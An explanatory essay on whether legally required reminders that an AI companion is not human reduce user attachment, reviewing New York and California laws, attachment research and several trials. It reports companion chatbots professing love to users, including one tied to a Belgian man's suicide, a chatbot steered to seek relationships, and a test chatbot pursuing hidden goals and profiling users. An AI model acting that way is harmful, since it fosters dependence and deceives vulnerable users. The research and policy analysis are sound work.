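# Whether telling users an AI companion is artificial undoes the attachment they have formed

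## The question, the terms and the reminder laws

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Companies such as Replika and Character.AI offer them, and some people use general assistants such as ChatGPT in the same way. Users can grow attached to a companion, seeking it out, turning to it for comfort and suffering when they lose it. Since 2025, a growing number of American states have passed laws requiring companies to tell users, often repeatedly, that the companion is not human. Lawmakers hope this will stop users from becoming too attached. Whether it can do that, and especially whether it can undo an existing attachment, depends on how facts about something affect people's feelings for it.

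### What New York and California require

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to the commencement note in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). Under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), an operator must give every user, adult or child, a clear and conspicuous notice at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The notice may be spoken or written and must state that "the user is not communicating with a human", but the law does not otherwise fix its wording.

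New York's law covers only some of the chatbots that people befriend. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), an AI companion is a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. A system must do all three to qualify. The definition excludes systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so someone who has fallen in love with a general assistant may never receive the notice New York requires.

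The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law firm Davis Polk (2025) pointed out that the statute has no rule for deciding when one interaction ends and the next begins, so it is unclear when the three hours start to run. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), a staff analysis of that state's bill, put average use of Character.AI at around two hours a day. A user at that rate would see one notice a day and would never see the three-hour one unless the operator treated separate sittings as a single interaction.

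California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026 and is narrower for adults. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human only "if a reasonable person" would otherwise be misled into thinking it was a person. A reasonable person using an app that advertises AI girlfriends is presumably not misled, so an adult there may be owed no notice. Recurring reminders are required only for users the operator knows are minors. The operator must tell them that they are interacting with AI and, at least every three hours of continuing use, remind them that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Regardless of users' ages, the platform must state that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, and the operator must maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts,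 as New York also requires. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

An earlier version of the California bill would have required the three-hour reminder for all users. Amendments of 4 September 2025 limited it to users known to be minors. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support, partly because the change sharply reduced notifications.

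Other states have since followed one model or the other. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with companion laws. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require some disclosure that the user is dealing with AI. The reminder schedules differ, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island, like New York, require a reminder every three hours for all users. Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon, like California, require it only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

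### Why lawmakers expect a reminder to work

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, explained the reasoning when the measure passed in May 2025. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* (2025), he said that people tend to anthropomorphize what they interact with, so even though "you know it's an AI", you begin to treat it as a human and react to it emotionally. He said a reminder "interrupts that process of, in some cases, developing feelings and emotional attachment".

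In that explanation, the reminder is meant to bring back to mind something users already know, that they are talking to an AI. Bores also speaks of feelings that are still developing, rather than feelings that have already formed. New York's statute requires the same message on the first day, when the user has no bond to lose, and a year later, when the user may have talked to the companion every night since.

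California's stated reasons focus more on harm to children. The bill's author called companion chatbots "uniquely addictive" and cited a Florida teenager who died by suicide after forming what the author described as an unhealthy emotional attachment to one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) found three purposes behind such disclosure rules generally: transparency, preventing deception, and curbing excessive engagement. Only the third depends on a theory of how attachment works. The first two are easy to defend even if the notice changes nobody's feelings, because people have a fair claim to know what they are talking to.

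### Four steps from the message to the behaviour

Spelled out, the theory that a disclosure reduces attachment has four steps:

1. The message tells the user something new.
2. The user believes it, and goes on believing it.
3. The user's feeling changes along with the belief.
4. The user's behaviour changes along with the feeling.

Each step depends on the one before, so modest losses compound. If seven in ten users passed each step, only about a quarter would reach the end (0.7 to the fourth power is 0.24). The steps also call for different kinds of evidence. Surveys of what users believe can settle the first. The second depends on how well corrections hold, which psychologists have studied for decades using false news reports and retracted evidence. The third is the least obvious, because a person can change their mind about something and still love it. The fourth can fail even when the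 third succeeds, because someone may feel less for a companion but keep opening the app out of habit or loneliness.

Bores's version replaces the first step with a weaker claim, that users know the companion is artificial but are not thinking about it. It still depends on the later steps, that remembering the companion is a program weakens the user's feeling and that this changes what the user does.

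A reminder might also shorten a session just by interrupting it, whatever it says. California's notice to minors combines the statement that the chatbot is artificial with advice to take a break, so if teenagers log off sooner after seeing it, it will be hard to tell which part was responsible. A fair test of the theory would compare the disclosure with a neutral interruption of the same length. It would also need to look for harm, since some critics argue that reminders can hurt the users they are meant to protect.

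### Three beliefs a disclosure might target

Someone who tells a user "It's not real" may be denying any of several beliefs. The user might believe that the companion is a human being, perhaps an employee typing the replies, that it is conscious, meaning that it has experiences of its own, or at least has feelings, or that it loves them. A user can easily hold one of these beliefs without the others. For example, a user might be certain that no person is typing and still think that the program enjoys the conversation, or think that it has feelings of some kind but doubt that any of them are love.

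New York's required notice addresses only the belief that the companion is human. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), an earlier bill from March of that year, would have required operators to state that the companion is a computer program and not a human being, and to add: "It is unable to feel human emotion." The enacted section has no such sentence, though some summaries describe it as if it did. For example, Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025), a law firm's guide for companies, incorrectly states that New York's notice must describe the AI as unable to feel human emotions. A user who reads only the legally required notice learns nothing about whether the companion feels anything. California's wording, "artificially generated and not human", gives a little more information about where the companion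 came from but also doesn't mention feelings.

Users do sometimes believe that a companion is human. The California staff analysis describes a Belgian father of two who, increasingly distressed about the climate, confided in a chatbot named Eliza, came to believe that it was a real person, and later took his own life. Someone in his position would learn something from the legal notice. But Eliza also wrote to him, about his wife, "I feel that you love me more than her". A notice that no human is present would not contradict that sentence, because the sentence is about feelings, not about whether Eliza is human.

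New York has since addressed all three beliefs for children by restricting what a chatbot may claim, rather than by adding a correction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, that the law bars companion chatbots from suggesting to anyone under 18 that they are a real person with emotions or opinions, or that they have an actual relationship with the child. The law does not extend this protection to adults, so a companion can still tell an adult in New York that it loves them immediately after a notice that it is not human.

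### Disclosure, reminder, warning and debunking

A disclosure is any statement to the user that the companion is artificial. A reminder is a disclosure repeated during use to someone who has been told before. Public debate tends to call both "disclaimers", though they serve different purposes. By these definitions, nearly every notice New York requires is a reminder, including those that open a new day's conversation, because every notice after the first repeats what the user has already been told.

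A warning is about a risk or a falsehood to come, and people receive it before or during exposure. California's statement that companion chatbots may not suit some minors is a vague warning. A more specific warning to new users might be that the companion will profess affection and that many people come to believe it.

Debunking means using argument to correct a belief that someone already holds. Debunking a user's belief that a companion loves them would mean explaining why its messages seem loving and why they are poor evidence of love. Neither New York nor California requires this. Evidence that debunking works therefore does not by itself show that a one-line notice does, and debunking might still work even if such notices fail.

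### What counts as attachment

The psychological idea of attachment began with John Bowlby's account of the bond between infants and their caregivers, and later researchers extended it to adults. Psychologists usually look for four markers. An attached person tries to stay close to the attachment figure, physically or in thought (proximity maintenance). In distress, the person turns to the figure for comfort (safe haven). The figure's support gives the person the confidence to explore and pursue goals (secure base). When the figure is absent or lost, the person feels sadness, grief and longing (separation distress).

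Whether bonds with chatbots meet this standard is disputed. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argued that they meet all four markers unusually strongly. Unlike a celebrity, a companion answers back. It seems to empathise, it validates without judging, and it is available at any hour, unlike most friends. It can also seem to need care in return, so a user who leaves gives up comfort and abandons something that appears to suffer. As evidence of closeness, De Freitas cited interviews with 14 daily Replika users and a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member. ChatGPT users in a similar survey ranked the assistant below every human relationship, which suggests that the bond depends heavily on the kind of chatbot and how people use it. As evidence that companions provide a safe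 haven, De Freitas cited experiments in which talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. The evidence for separation distress is the grief that users expressed when Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature.

The evidence that companions serve as a secure base is more limited, as De Freitas concedes. In one six-week trial, students with a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students without one. This benefit extended beyond their use of the companion, but the trial does not show that students ventured further because they had the companion to return to, or that another kind of support would have helped less.

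Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, set a stricter test and concluded that no current tie between a human and a robot passes it. They follow the psychologist Mary Ainsworth in distinguishing attachments from other affectional bonds. An affectional bond lasts, is specific to one partner, matters emotionally, and makes the person want to stay close and feel distress at involuntary separation. It becomes an attachment only if the person also seeks security and comfort from the partner and uses the partner as a base for exploring. Khan and Blagrove want researchers to look for this in how people behave when they are frightened, ill, exhausted or alone, and they give little weight to questionnaires. The evidence they describe is weak by that standard, since in one review of thirty human–robot studies, every study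 relied on subjective measures, sixteen lasted less than a day, and only five ran for two months or more.

Research on chatbots has a related problem. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 scoping review of problematic AI use, found eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence on AI. Only three measured it as an emotional relationship. The other five used addiction frameworks, although they were examining something closer to attachment. A high score on an addiction scale could reflect love, compulsion or just heavy use.

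The two sides disagree more about what would prove attachment than about what users feel. Khan and Blagrove accept that people grieve when companion apps shut down, and they count such grief as part of an affectional bond. They also see no barrier in principle to such attachment, since researchers have already applied the strict criteria to pets and to believers' relationships with God. Their objection applies most to brief laboratory meetings with robots, and less to people who have confided in the same companion for months. Still, De Freitas's evidence consists largely of interviews, ratings, Reddit posts and loneliness experiments, much of it from De Freitas's own research group. A stronger test would offer distressed users both their own companion and an equally capable chatbot with no shared history, and record which one they turned to and which one calmed them.

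So far there is reasonable evidence that users seek closeness to AI companions, turn to them for comfort and are distressed at losing them, but not that they use them as a secure base. Attachment here therefore means an emotional bond with the first three features. This looser sense is enough for judging the reminder laws, because lawmakers worry about these three features and a reminder would have to weaken them.

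That definition, the four markers and Ainsworth's stricter criteria do not mention what the person believes the partner to be. Pet owners can meet them while knowing that their pet is not human. Attachment theory therefore does not imply that changing a person's belief about the partner will change their feelings, and that claim needs its own evidence.

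## How people become attached to something they know is artificial

Most users of AI companions appear to know that they are talking to software, and many become attached anyway. Telling these users that the companion is artificial gives them no new information. Some users do hold beliefs that a correction could address, but these are mostly about whether the companion is conscious or cares for them, and the notices in New York and California do not mention either.

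### Emotional responses to earlier computers

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA (not the chatbot of the same name in the Belgian case), a program that held typed conversations. ELIZA searched each message for keywords and used fixed rules to turn the user's own words into a reply. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. If someone typed that their mother took care of them, the program might ask who else in the family did. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months and still, after a few exchanges with it, asked him to leave the room.

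Weizenbaum took such reactions as a sign that even a simple program could produce delusional thinking in normal people. The secretary's request for privacy is weak evidence of delusion, since people also want privacy when writing in a diary. But it does suggest that someone can know exactly what a program is and still treat a conversation with it as personal.

Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, and his colleagues later studied such responses in experiments. In one, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on that same computer rated it more favorably than those who used a different machine, as if out of politeness. Participants denied that they would ever be polite to a computer. In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Youngme Moon argued that people apply social habits to computers automatically, without believing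 that the computer is human.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites recent evidence that this idea, known as "computers are social actors", no longer applies to desktop computers because they are now too mundane. But a chatbot that converses fluently offers many more social cues than a 1990s desktop did. Being polite to a machine is also very different from becoming attached to it. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) observes that the theory helps explain why people respond socially to a machine, but not why the exchanges become intimate over time.

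### Which users hold false beliefs

Few users seem to believe that a human is typing the replies. One exception is the Belgian father who came to think his chatbot was a real person. Recent surveys of companion users have not included a direct question about this, so nobody knows how many others there are. These are the users who would learn something new from New York's notice.

Some chatbot users believe that AI is already sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 101 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, all of whom had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Among the Replika users, 27.7% thought that some existing AI was already sentient, compared with 8.9% of the ChatGPT users. Replika users also rated their own chatbot as far more sentient than ChatGPT users did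 (5.43 on average, against 2.14) and reported much more love for it (6.61 against 2.44).

Replika users were more willing than the other group to confide in their chatbot, for example by admitting their worst mistakes (5.74 against 4.03), but both groups trusted their chatbot's competence about equally (4.56 against 4.49). So Replika users were not simply more credulous about what the software could do. However, the groups may have differed from the start. Replika users were more inclined to attribute a spirit or humanlike qualities to machines in general, and people with that inclination may be more likely to choose Replika.

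Belief in AI sentience is also fairly common among people who have no AI companion. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which one in five American adults thought that some AI systems were already sentient. It is harder to establish whether an AI is sentient than whether a human is typing, because there is no agreed test for consciousness. A company that told users their companion feels nothing would be stating a widely held view rather than an established fact.

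The belief that a companion cares about its user may be the most common belief among attached users. Chen and colleagues surveyed 673 Chinese users of conversational AI, of whom 474 regarded their AI as a confidant, friend, romantic partner or family member. The questionnaire measured what the researchers call emotional realism with five items, including believing that the AI genuinely cares, feeling that the emotional connection is mutual, and being willing to believe that the AI has independent consciousness. The 474 averaged 4.13 out of 5 on the five items. Because the researchers recruited by quota, the result is weak evidence of how common such users are, but it suggests that attached users often accept statements that a blunt correction would contradict.

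A notice that the companion is not human does not change a user's belief that it is conscious or loves them. For a small number of people, such beliefs become part of a delusion.

### Knowing and feeling at once

Users attached to an AI companion often say both that it is software and that their feelings for it are real. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,506 of the top-ranked posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. One topic they identified was feeling real emotion toward something the user knows to be artificial. They report that this topic made up 32% of all discussions, but that figure appears to be its share of a broader romance theme, which made up 17% of posts. The topic would then account for about 5% of the sample, or some 80 posts.

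In one of these posts, a user described regularly questioning a companion called Wren about its code and how it produced its answers. The user was in effect getting far more detailed reminders than the reminder laws require. The user wrote that this openness was part of the reason for falling in love, and that it had "Only made my feelings stronger, weirdly."

The forum cannot show how many users think their partner is conscious, because its moderators ban discussion of AI sentience. People who are happy with their relationships are probably also overrepresented in its most popular posts. Manoli and colleagues interviewed 15 Replika users and 15 ChatGPT users. One man considered himself his Replika's husband and said they had a virtual baby on the way, but he called their shared world "make-believe" and was "not ready" to believe that she truly had thoughts and emotions. A ChatGPT user doubted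 that the chatbot was alive but said deleting the app would feel like "killing it". About half the Replika interviewees thought their companion's humanlike qualities were genuine. The others were ambivalent or held back from saying so, a pattern the researchers call "bounded personhood".

Most of these interviewees said the conversation felt real and natural while it was happening, but when they stopped to think, they recognised that it could not be authentic. This gives some support to Bores's argument for New York's law, that users know the facts but lose sight of them while chatting. It does not show that users' feelings fade when they remember those facts. The man with the virtual family had evidently thought about what his Replika was, and was still in the relationship after two years.

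Chen and colleagues found the same tension in interviews with 52 emotionally attached users in China. Twenty-one spoke of their AI as having a consciousness of its own, and 14 described it as fundamentally a data-driven program. The two views often came up together. The researchers compare this to the willing suspension of disbelief, in which people choose to put the experience ahead of what they know.

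Their questionnaire is less useful on this point because it measures only one side of the tension. Early versions included statements describing the AI as, for example, "ultimately just a program". The researchers dropped these because they grouped together statistically instead of acting as the opposite of emotional realism. They attributed this to the reversed wording, a common problem in questionnaires. But the same pattern could appear if many users agreed both that the AI is just a program and that it cares about them. A high score on emotional realism therefore does not mean that a user has forgotten what the companion is.

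### How the bond grows

Many people with an AI partner did not set out to find one. Of the Reddit posts, 10.2% described a relationship that grew out of using a chatbot for something else, such as work, and 6.5% a deliberate search for a companion. ChatGPT was the partner in 36.7% of posts and Replika in only 1.6%, though Replika users have their own forums.

Hwang and colleagues explain the growth of such bonds with social penetration theory, which psychologists developed to describe human friendships. People grow closer by telling each other personal things, and as they grow closer they tell each other more. With a chatbot, the user confides something and gets a warm, relevant reply. Nothing bad follows, so the user confides something more personal the next time. The chatbot is available at any hour, and the user can return to the same subject as often as they like. After some months, the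 user has a shared history with it that no other partner, human or artificial, can immediately match.

Not being judged seems to matter a great deal to users. A woman whose disability kept her largely at home told Manoli and colleagues that her Replika was "probably not going to reject me". A manager asked ChatGPT questions that he was too embarrassed to ask at work. Both were drawn to the companion partly because it was artificial. Telling such users that no human is present might even reassure them, since it confirms that nobody will think less of them.

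Users also look after their companions. The woman with the disability backed up her Replika's chats at least once a month because she felt an obligation to it. Some of the people Chen and colleagues interviewed comforted their AI when it seemed upset, or felt guilty about neglecting it. This effort can deepen a commitment, as it does between people, and it makes leaving feel like letting someone down.

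Another user was discussing unconditional love with her Replika when she asked whether it should advise her to delete the app. It replied that it wanted a holiday of a week or two. She was heartbroken and begged for forgiveness, then erased the conversation from its memory. Her distress was like that of someone whose partner had left, but she ended it in a way that only software allows.

A bond may also depend partly on habits that users bring to it. Hwang and colleagues asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. If people relate to a new chatbot much as they do to their own companion, a reminder would have to change more than their opinion of one product to undo the attachment.

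### A trial that varied how much a chatbot sought a relationship

Interviews cannot show what causes attachment, but randomised trials can test possible causes. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two such trials, with 3,534 UK adults in total. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and, about a month later, answered further questions.

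The researchers controlled how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. A relationship-seeking chatbot shows personality and humour, claims emotions and experiences, talks about itself and signals that it is invested in the bond. To produce this behaviour, they collected thousands of paired replies, one relationship-seeking and one cold and formal. They used these to find a steering vector, a list of numbers that could be added to the model's internal calculations to make the first kind of reply more likely. If h stands for the model's internal state at one layer and v for the vector, the altered state is

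h′ = h + λv

where λ sets the strength. At λ = +1 the chatbot strongly sought a relationship, at −1 it avoided one, and at 0 it behaved normally. Each participant had one of five settings from −1 to +1 throughout. Ordinary written instructions would have been less reliable. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner partway through a conversation, models following instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model hardly changed.

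The trial also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. The table compares people whose chatbot sought a relationship (λ above 0) with people whose chatbot avoided one (λ below 0). All measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure in the four-week trial | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (separation distress) | +6.04 |
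| Feeling connected and understood | +10.34 |
| Relying on the AI or wishing to consult it | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Finding the AI engaging | +7.40 |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

Participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, so the chatbot's manner caused these differences. The attachment was mild in absolute terms. Average scores for separation distress, feeling understood and reliance all fell between about 42 and 50, slightly below the midpoint of the scale. The participants were ordinary adults paid to take part, and many might never have sought out a companion.

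Separation distress, enjoyment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate setting, around λ = 0.5, rather than at the strongest, and a chatbot that gushed put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model corresponded to about λ = 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already more than halfway to the level that produced the most attachment.

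Enjoyment fell over the month while attachment grew. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was about four points. People also felt less understood over time. Yet separation distress rose by almost two points a week overall, and faster with relationship-seeking chatbots. Addiction researchers make a similar distinction between liking something and wanting it, because people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

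Much of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. Some of it may reflect the approaching end of the study more than a steadily deepening bond. But distress at an approaching loss is part of attachment, so it is still some evidence that participants had become attached.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and distress had risen or fallen. In 23%, distress rose while liking fell, which the researchers regard as a sign of developing dependency. They estimated one additional case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. This measure is loose because it counts only the direction of change, so a slight rise in distress is treated the same as a large one.

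People randomly assigned to discuss emotional topics scored 8.61 points higher on reliance than people assigned to discuss policy, and that gap widened over the month, which fits the idea that confiding deepens the bond. The AI's memory of earlier conversations, which was also randomly assigned, made surprisingly little difference and had no effect on most outcomes. A month of relationship-seeking AI made participants somewhat more attached but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

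The researchers measured behaviour mainly by whether participants said goodbye to the chatbot. At the end, they told participants that the servers were about to shut down and let them finish at once or stay to say goodbye. Staying took time and earned no extra money. Even so, 44% stayed, and they reported much more separation distress than those who left (65.6 against 35.9). Moderately relationship-seeking chatbots drew the most goodbyes, but the coldest ones also drew quite a few, so there was no significant average difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to those trials, so the extra weeks may not have caused the difference.

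Saying goodbye is also a weak measure of continued heavy use, the behaviour that lawmakers care about. Nobody in the trial could keep the chatbot, and the trial measured only whether people wanted to seek AI companionship later, rather than whether they did.

Participants knew throughout that they were talking to an AI, and each Friday they were reminded of it when they rated statements such as "I felt connected to the AI during our conversations". Their attachment still grew, which shows that people can become attached while regularly reading that their partner is an AI. The trial had no group without these reminders, so it does not show that reminders have no effect.

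### Seeming conscious and being judged conscious

Kirk and colleagues asked participants how conscious AI assistants seem during interactions. A separate measure combined participants' answers about whether AI assistants really are conscious, feel emotions, are aware of their own existence, and feel pleasure or pain.

After four weeks, people who used relationship-seeking chatbots rated AI 11.01 points higher on how conscious it seemed and 4.93 points higher on whether it really was conscious. Most participants still judged that AI was not truly conscious. The two ratings were only weakly correlated (about 0.3), so how conscious an AI seemed to someone was a poor predictor of whether that person believed it was conscious.

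Telling these users that the companion is not conscious would therefore repeat what most of them already thought. It might correct the minority who disagreed, but the larger effect was on how the AI seemed in conversation. Being told a fact may not change that, just as a stick half in water still looks bent to people who know it is straight.

The trial also shows that conversations with an AI can change people's beliefs about whether it is conscious. A single session had no detectable effect on these beliefs, but four weeks of talking to a relationship-seeking AI did. A user's beliefs could therefore start out accurate and become less so with daily use, and a notice at sign-up would come too early to correct that. This is a better reason to repeat a disclosure than the idea that users forget they are talking to software, but the repeated message would have to address consciousness.

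### Two further trials, on belief and on use

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, examined who sees a mind in a companion. They randomly assigned 183 people to talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks, and analysed the 155 who finished. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

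Participants who had said on the first day that they wanted company or support anthropomorphised Replika more, crediting it with more experience, agency, consciousness and human likeness (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness was almost uncorrelated with anthropomorphism (0.03), which suggests that actively wanting company matters more than lacking it. People who anthropomorphised Replika more also reported that it had a larger effect, usually a good one, on their interactions with family and friends, but their scores on a separate measure of social health did not support this.

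The researchers did not randomly assign how much participants anthropomorphised Replika, so these links do not show that seeing a mind in it changed anyone's relationships. People who like a chatbot may both see more of a mind in it and describe its effects more favourably. Participants even anthropomorphised the word games to some extent. But if wanting company does lead people to see a mind in a companion, correcting the belief would not remove that desire, and users would have the same reason to form the belief again.

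*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or one of two kinds of voice, for personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with it each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to spend, so heavy use may have made some of them dependent, while others may have used it heavily because they were already lonely or becoming attached. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

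Its results on confiding partly conflict with those of Kirk and colleagues. People assigned to personal topics tended to become slightly less emotionally dependent than people free to talk about anything, whereas in the British trial emotional topics increased reliance. But the British comparison group debated government policy, and "reliance" in that trial included acting on the AI's advice. Confiding probably helps bonds to form, but how much may depend on what people would otherwise have talked about.

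### Information that does come as news

Even people who know a companion is software can learn new facts about it. Yun and colleagues built a chatbot named Day, which pursued a hidden goal in each conversation, and had 22 adults talk to it over a month. In interviews afterwards, they showed participants those goals, the strategies behind Day's replies and the profiles it had built of them. Some participants felt empowered by this, while others were disenchanted.

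The study was small and did not measure attachment before and after, so it cannot show whether the disenchantment lasted or weakened anyone's bond. Participants had known all along that Day was an AI, but some were disturbed to learn what it had been trying to do in their conversations. Neither New York's notice nor California's includes that kind of information.

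## Experiments that label the same partner human or AI

Disclosing that a partner is an AI should affect someone most if they think they are talking to a person. Psychologists can create that situation by showing all participants the same messages and telling some that a human wrote them and others that an AI did. Any difference between the two groups' responses is the label effect. Most companion users already know they are talking to an AI, so a reminder would probably change their feelings less than the label does in these experiments.

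### Fifteen minutes of personal questions

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, tested how labelling a partner as human or AI affects closeness between strangers. They ran two linked online experiments with 492 university students in Germany, aged 18 to 35. The students went through a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. It takes about 15 minutes, and psychologists have long used it to make strangers feel close.

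Each student answered three warm-up questions about their name, home and studies, then eight main questions. Some students got small talk, while others got personal questions, such as what their most treasured memory was or what they valued most in a friendship. After typing each answer, the student read the partner's answer to the same question.

Kleinert and colleagues had collected all the partner's answers in advance and used random pauses to make the exchange seem live. Half the answers came from six students who had answered the questions in a laboratory. The other half came from PaLM 2, a Google language model, which the researchers had asked in February 2024 to invent six students and answer as them. The partner therefore never responded to anything the participant wrote, which made the conversation much more limited than those any companion app offers.

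The experiment on labels had 334 students and used only the personal questions. Some students read the human answers and others read the language model's. Within each group, the researchers told some students that their partner was a human and others that it was an AI. The students then rated how close they felt to the partner, from 1 to 9, by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles that represented themselves and the partner. More overlap between the circles meant more closeness.

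Students whose partner was labelled human ended with an average closeness score of 4.17, compared with 3.72 for students whose partner was labelled AI. The 0.45 gap is statistically significant but small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread). Roughly 60% of the students in the human-label group felt closer to their partner than the average student in the AI-label group did. The label accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in closeness.

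The table shows all four groups. The two final scores marked "about" follow from the published averages.

| Who wrote the answers | Label | Rise in closeness | Final closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Human | 1.33 | 4.48 |
| Language model | AI | 1.02 | about 3.7 |
| Human | Human | 1.07 | 3.85 |
| Human | AI | 1.03 | about 3.7 |

Students who read the language model's answers under an AI label gained about three quarters as much closeness as students who thought the same answers were human, so disclosure did not prevent closeness. The partner presented itself as a 25-year-old student with a home town and a degree course, a life that anyone who believed the label knew was invented.

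The results for the language model's answers are more relevant to AI companions. For these answers, final closeness was about 0.7 points lower under the AI label, a larger drop than the average. Under the human label, the model created more closeness than the human partners did, apparently because its answers contained more about itself, its emotions and its relationships. It no longer had this advantage under the AI label. However, the label's effect did not differ significantly between the model's answers and the human ones, so the larger drop may be due to chance.

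Much of the gap between the labels also seems to have existed before the personal questions began. Subtracting the rise from the final score puts the human-label groups at about 2.96 after the warm-up and the AI-label groups at about 2.69, a gap of 0.27 compared with 0.45 at the end. This estimate is rough, because the two human-label groups started nearly 0.4 apart even though they had been treated identically up to then. But it suggests that the AI label lowered people's first impressions at least as much as it slowed the later rise, and someone who has had a companion for a year formed their first impression long ago.

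Kleinert and colleagues looked for the reason in what the students wrote. Students who thought their partner was an AI wrote about 182 words in total, 8% less than the 198 written by students who thought it was human. Students who wrote more also tended to feel closer to their partner (a correlation of 0.26). The share of personal and emotional words was almost identical under the two labels, so students confided in the AI just as readily. The researchers took the lower word count as a sign of lower motivation.

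That explanation is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory, and students may instead have written less because they already felt less close. If it is right, disclosure works mainly by discouraging people from putting effort into a new acquaintance, and someone who has written to a companion every night for months has already put in that effort.

The label also affected some students more than others. Students who cared strongly about the welfare of people and nature felt closer to their partner than other students did, but only when it was labelled human. This was another exploratory result, and the evidence for it was weak, but it suggests that the people put off by a disclosure may be those who were least likely to form a relationship with an AI companion anyway.

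### Feeling heard and cared for

Besides closeness, users want a companion to make them feel heard. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complicated situation in their own lives, then sent each of them a reply from either another participant or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. The replies were matched for length. The researchers varied the label separately, so some people read a chatbot's reply believing that a person had written it, and others the reverse.

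A Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, reanalyzed the published data from 455 participants. On a seven-point scale, people felt less heard when they thought the reply came from an AI (5.13) than when they thought it came from a human (5.81). The difference is about half a standard deviation, twice the average effect on closeness in the German experiment. The label had the same effect whether a human or the chatbot had written the reply.

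Among the other questions, participants' sense of connection to the sender fell most, from 4.88 to 3.94. Their rating of how accurately the reply captured what they had said fell least, from 5.75 to 5.44, so they largely accepted that an AI had understood the content of their story.

Whatever the label, people felt more heard by the chatbot's replies than by the human replies (5.74 against 5.17), and this gain was nearly as large as the loss from the AI label. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, pointed out that the AI and human replies made people feel equally heard when the labels were accurate. Accurate labels therefore removed the chatbot's lead over a human stranger.

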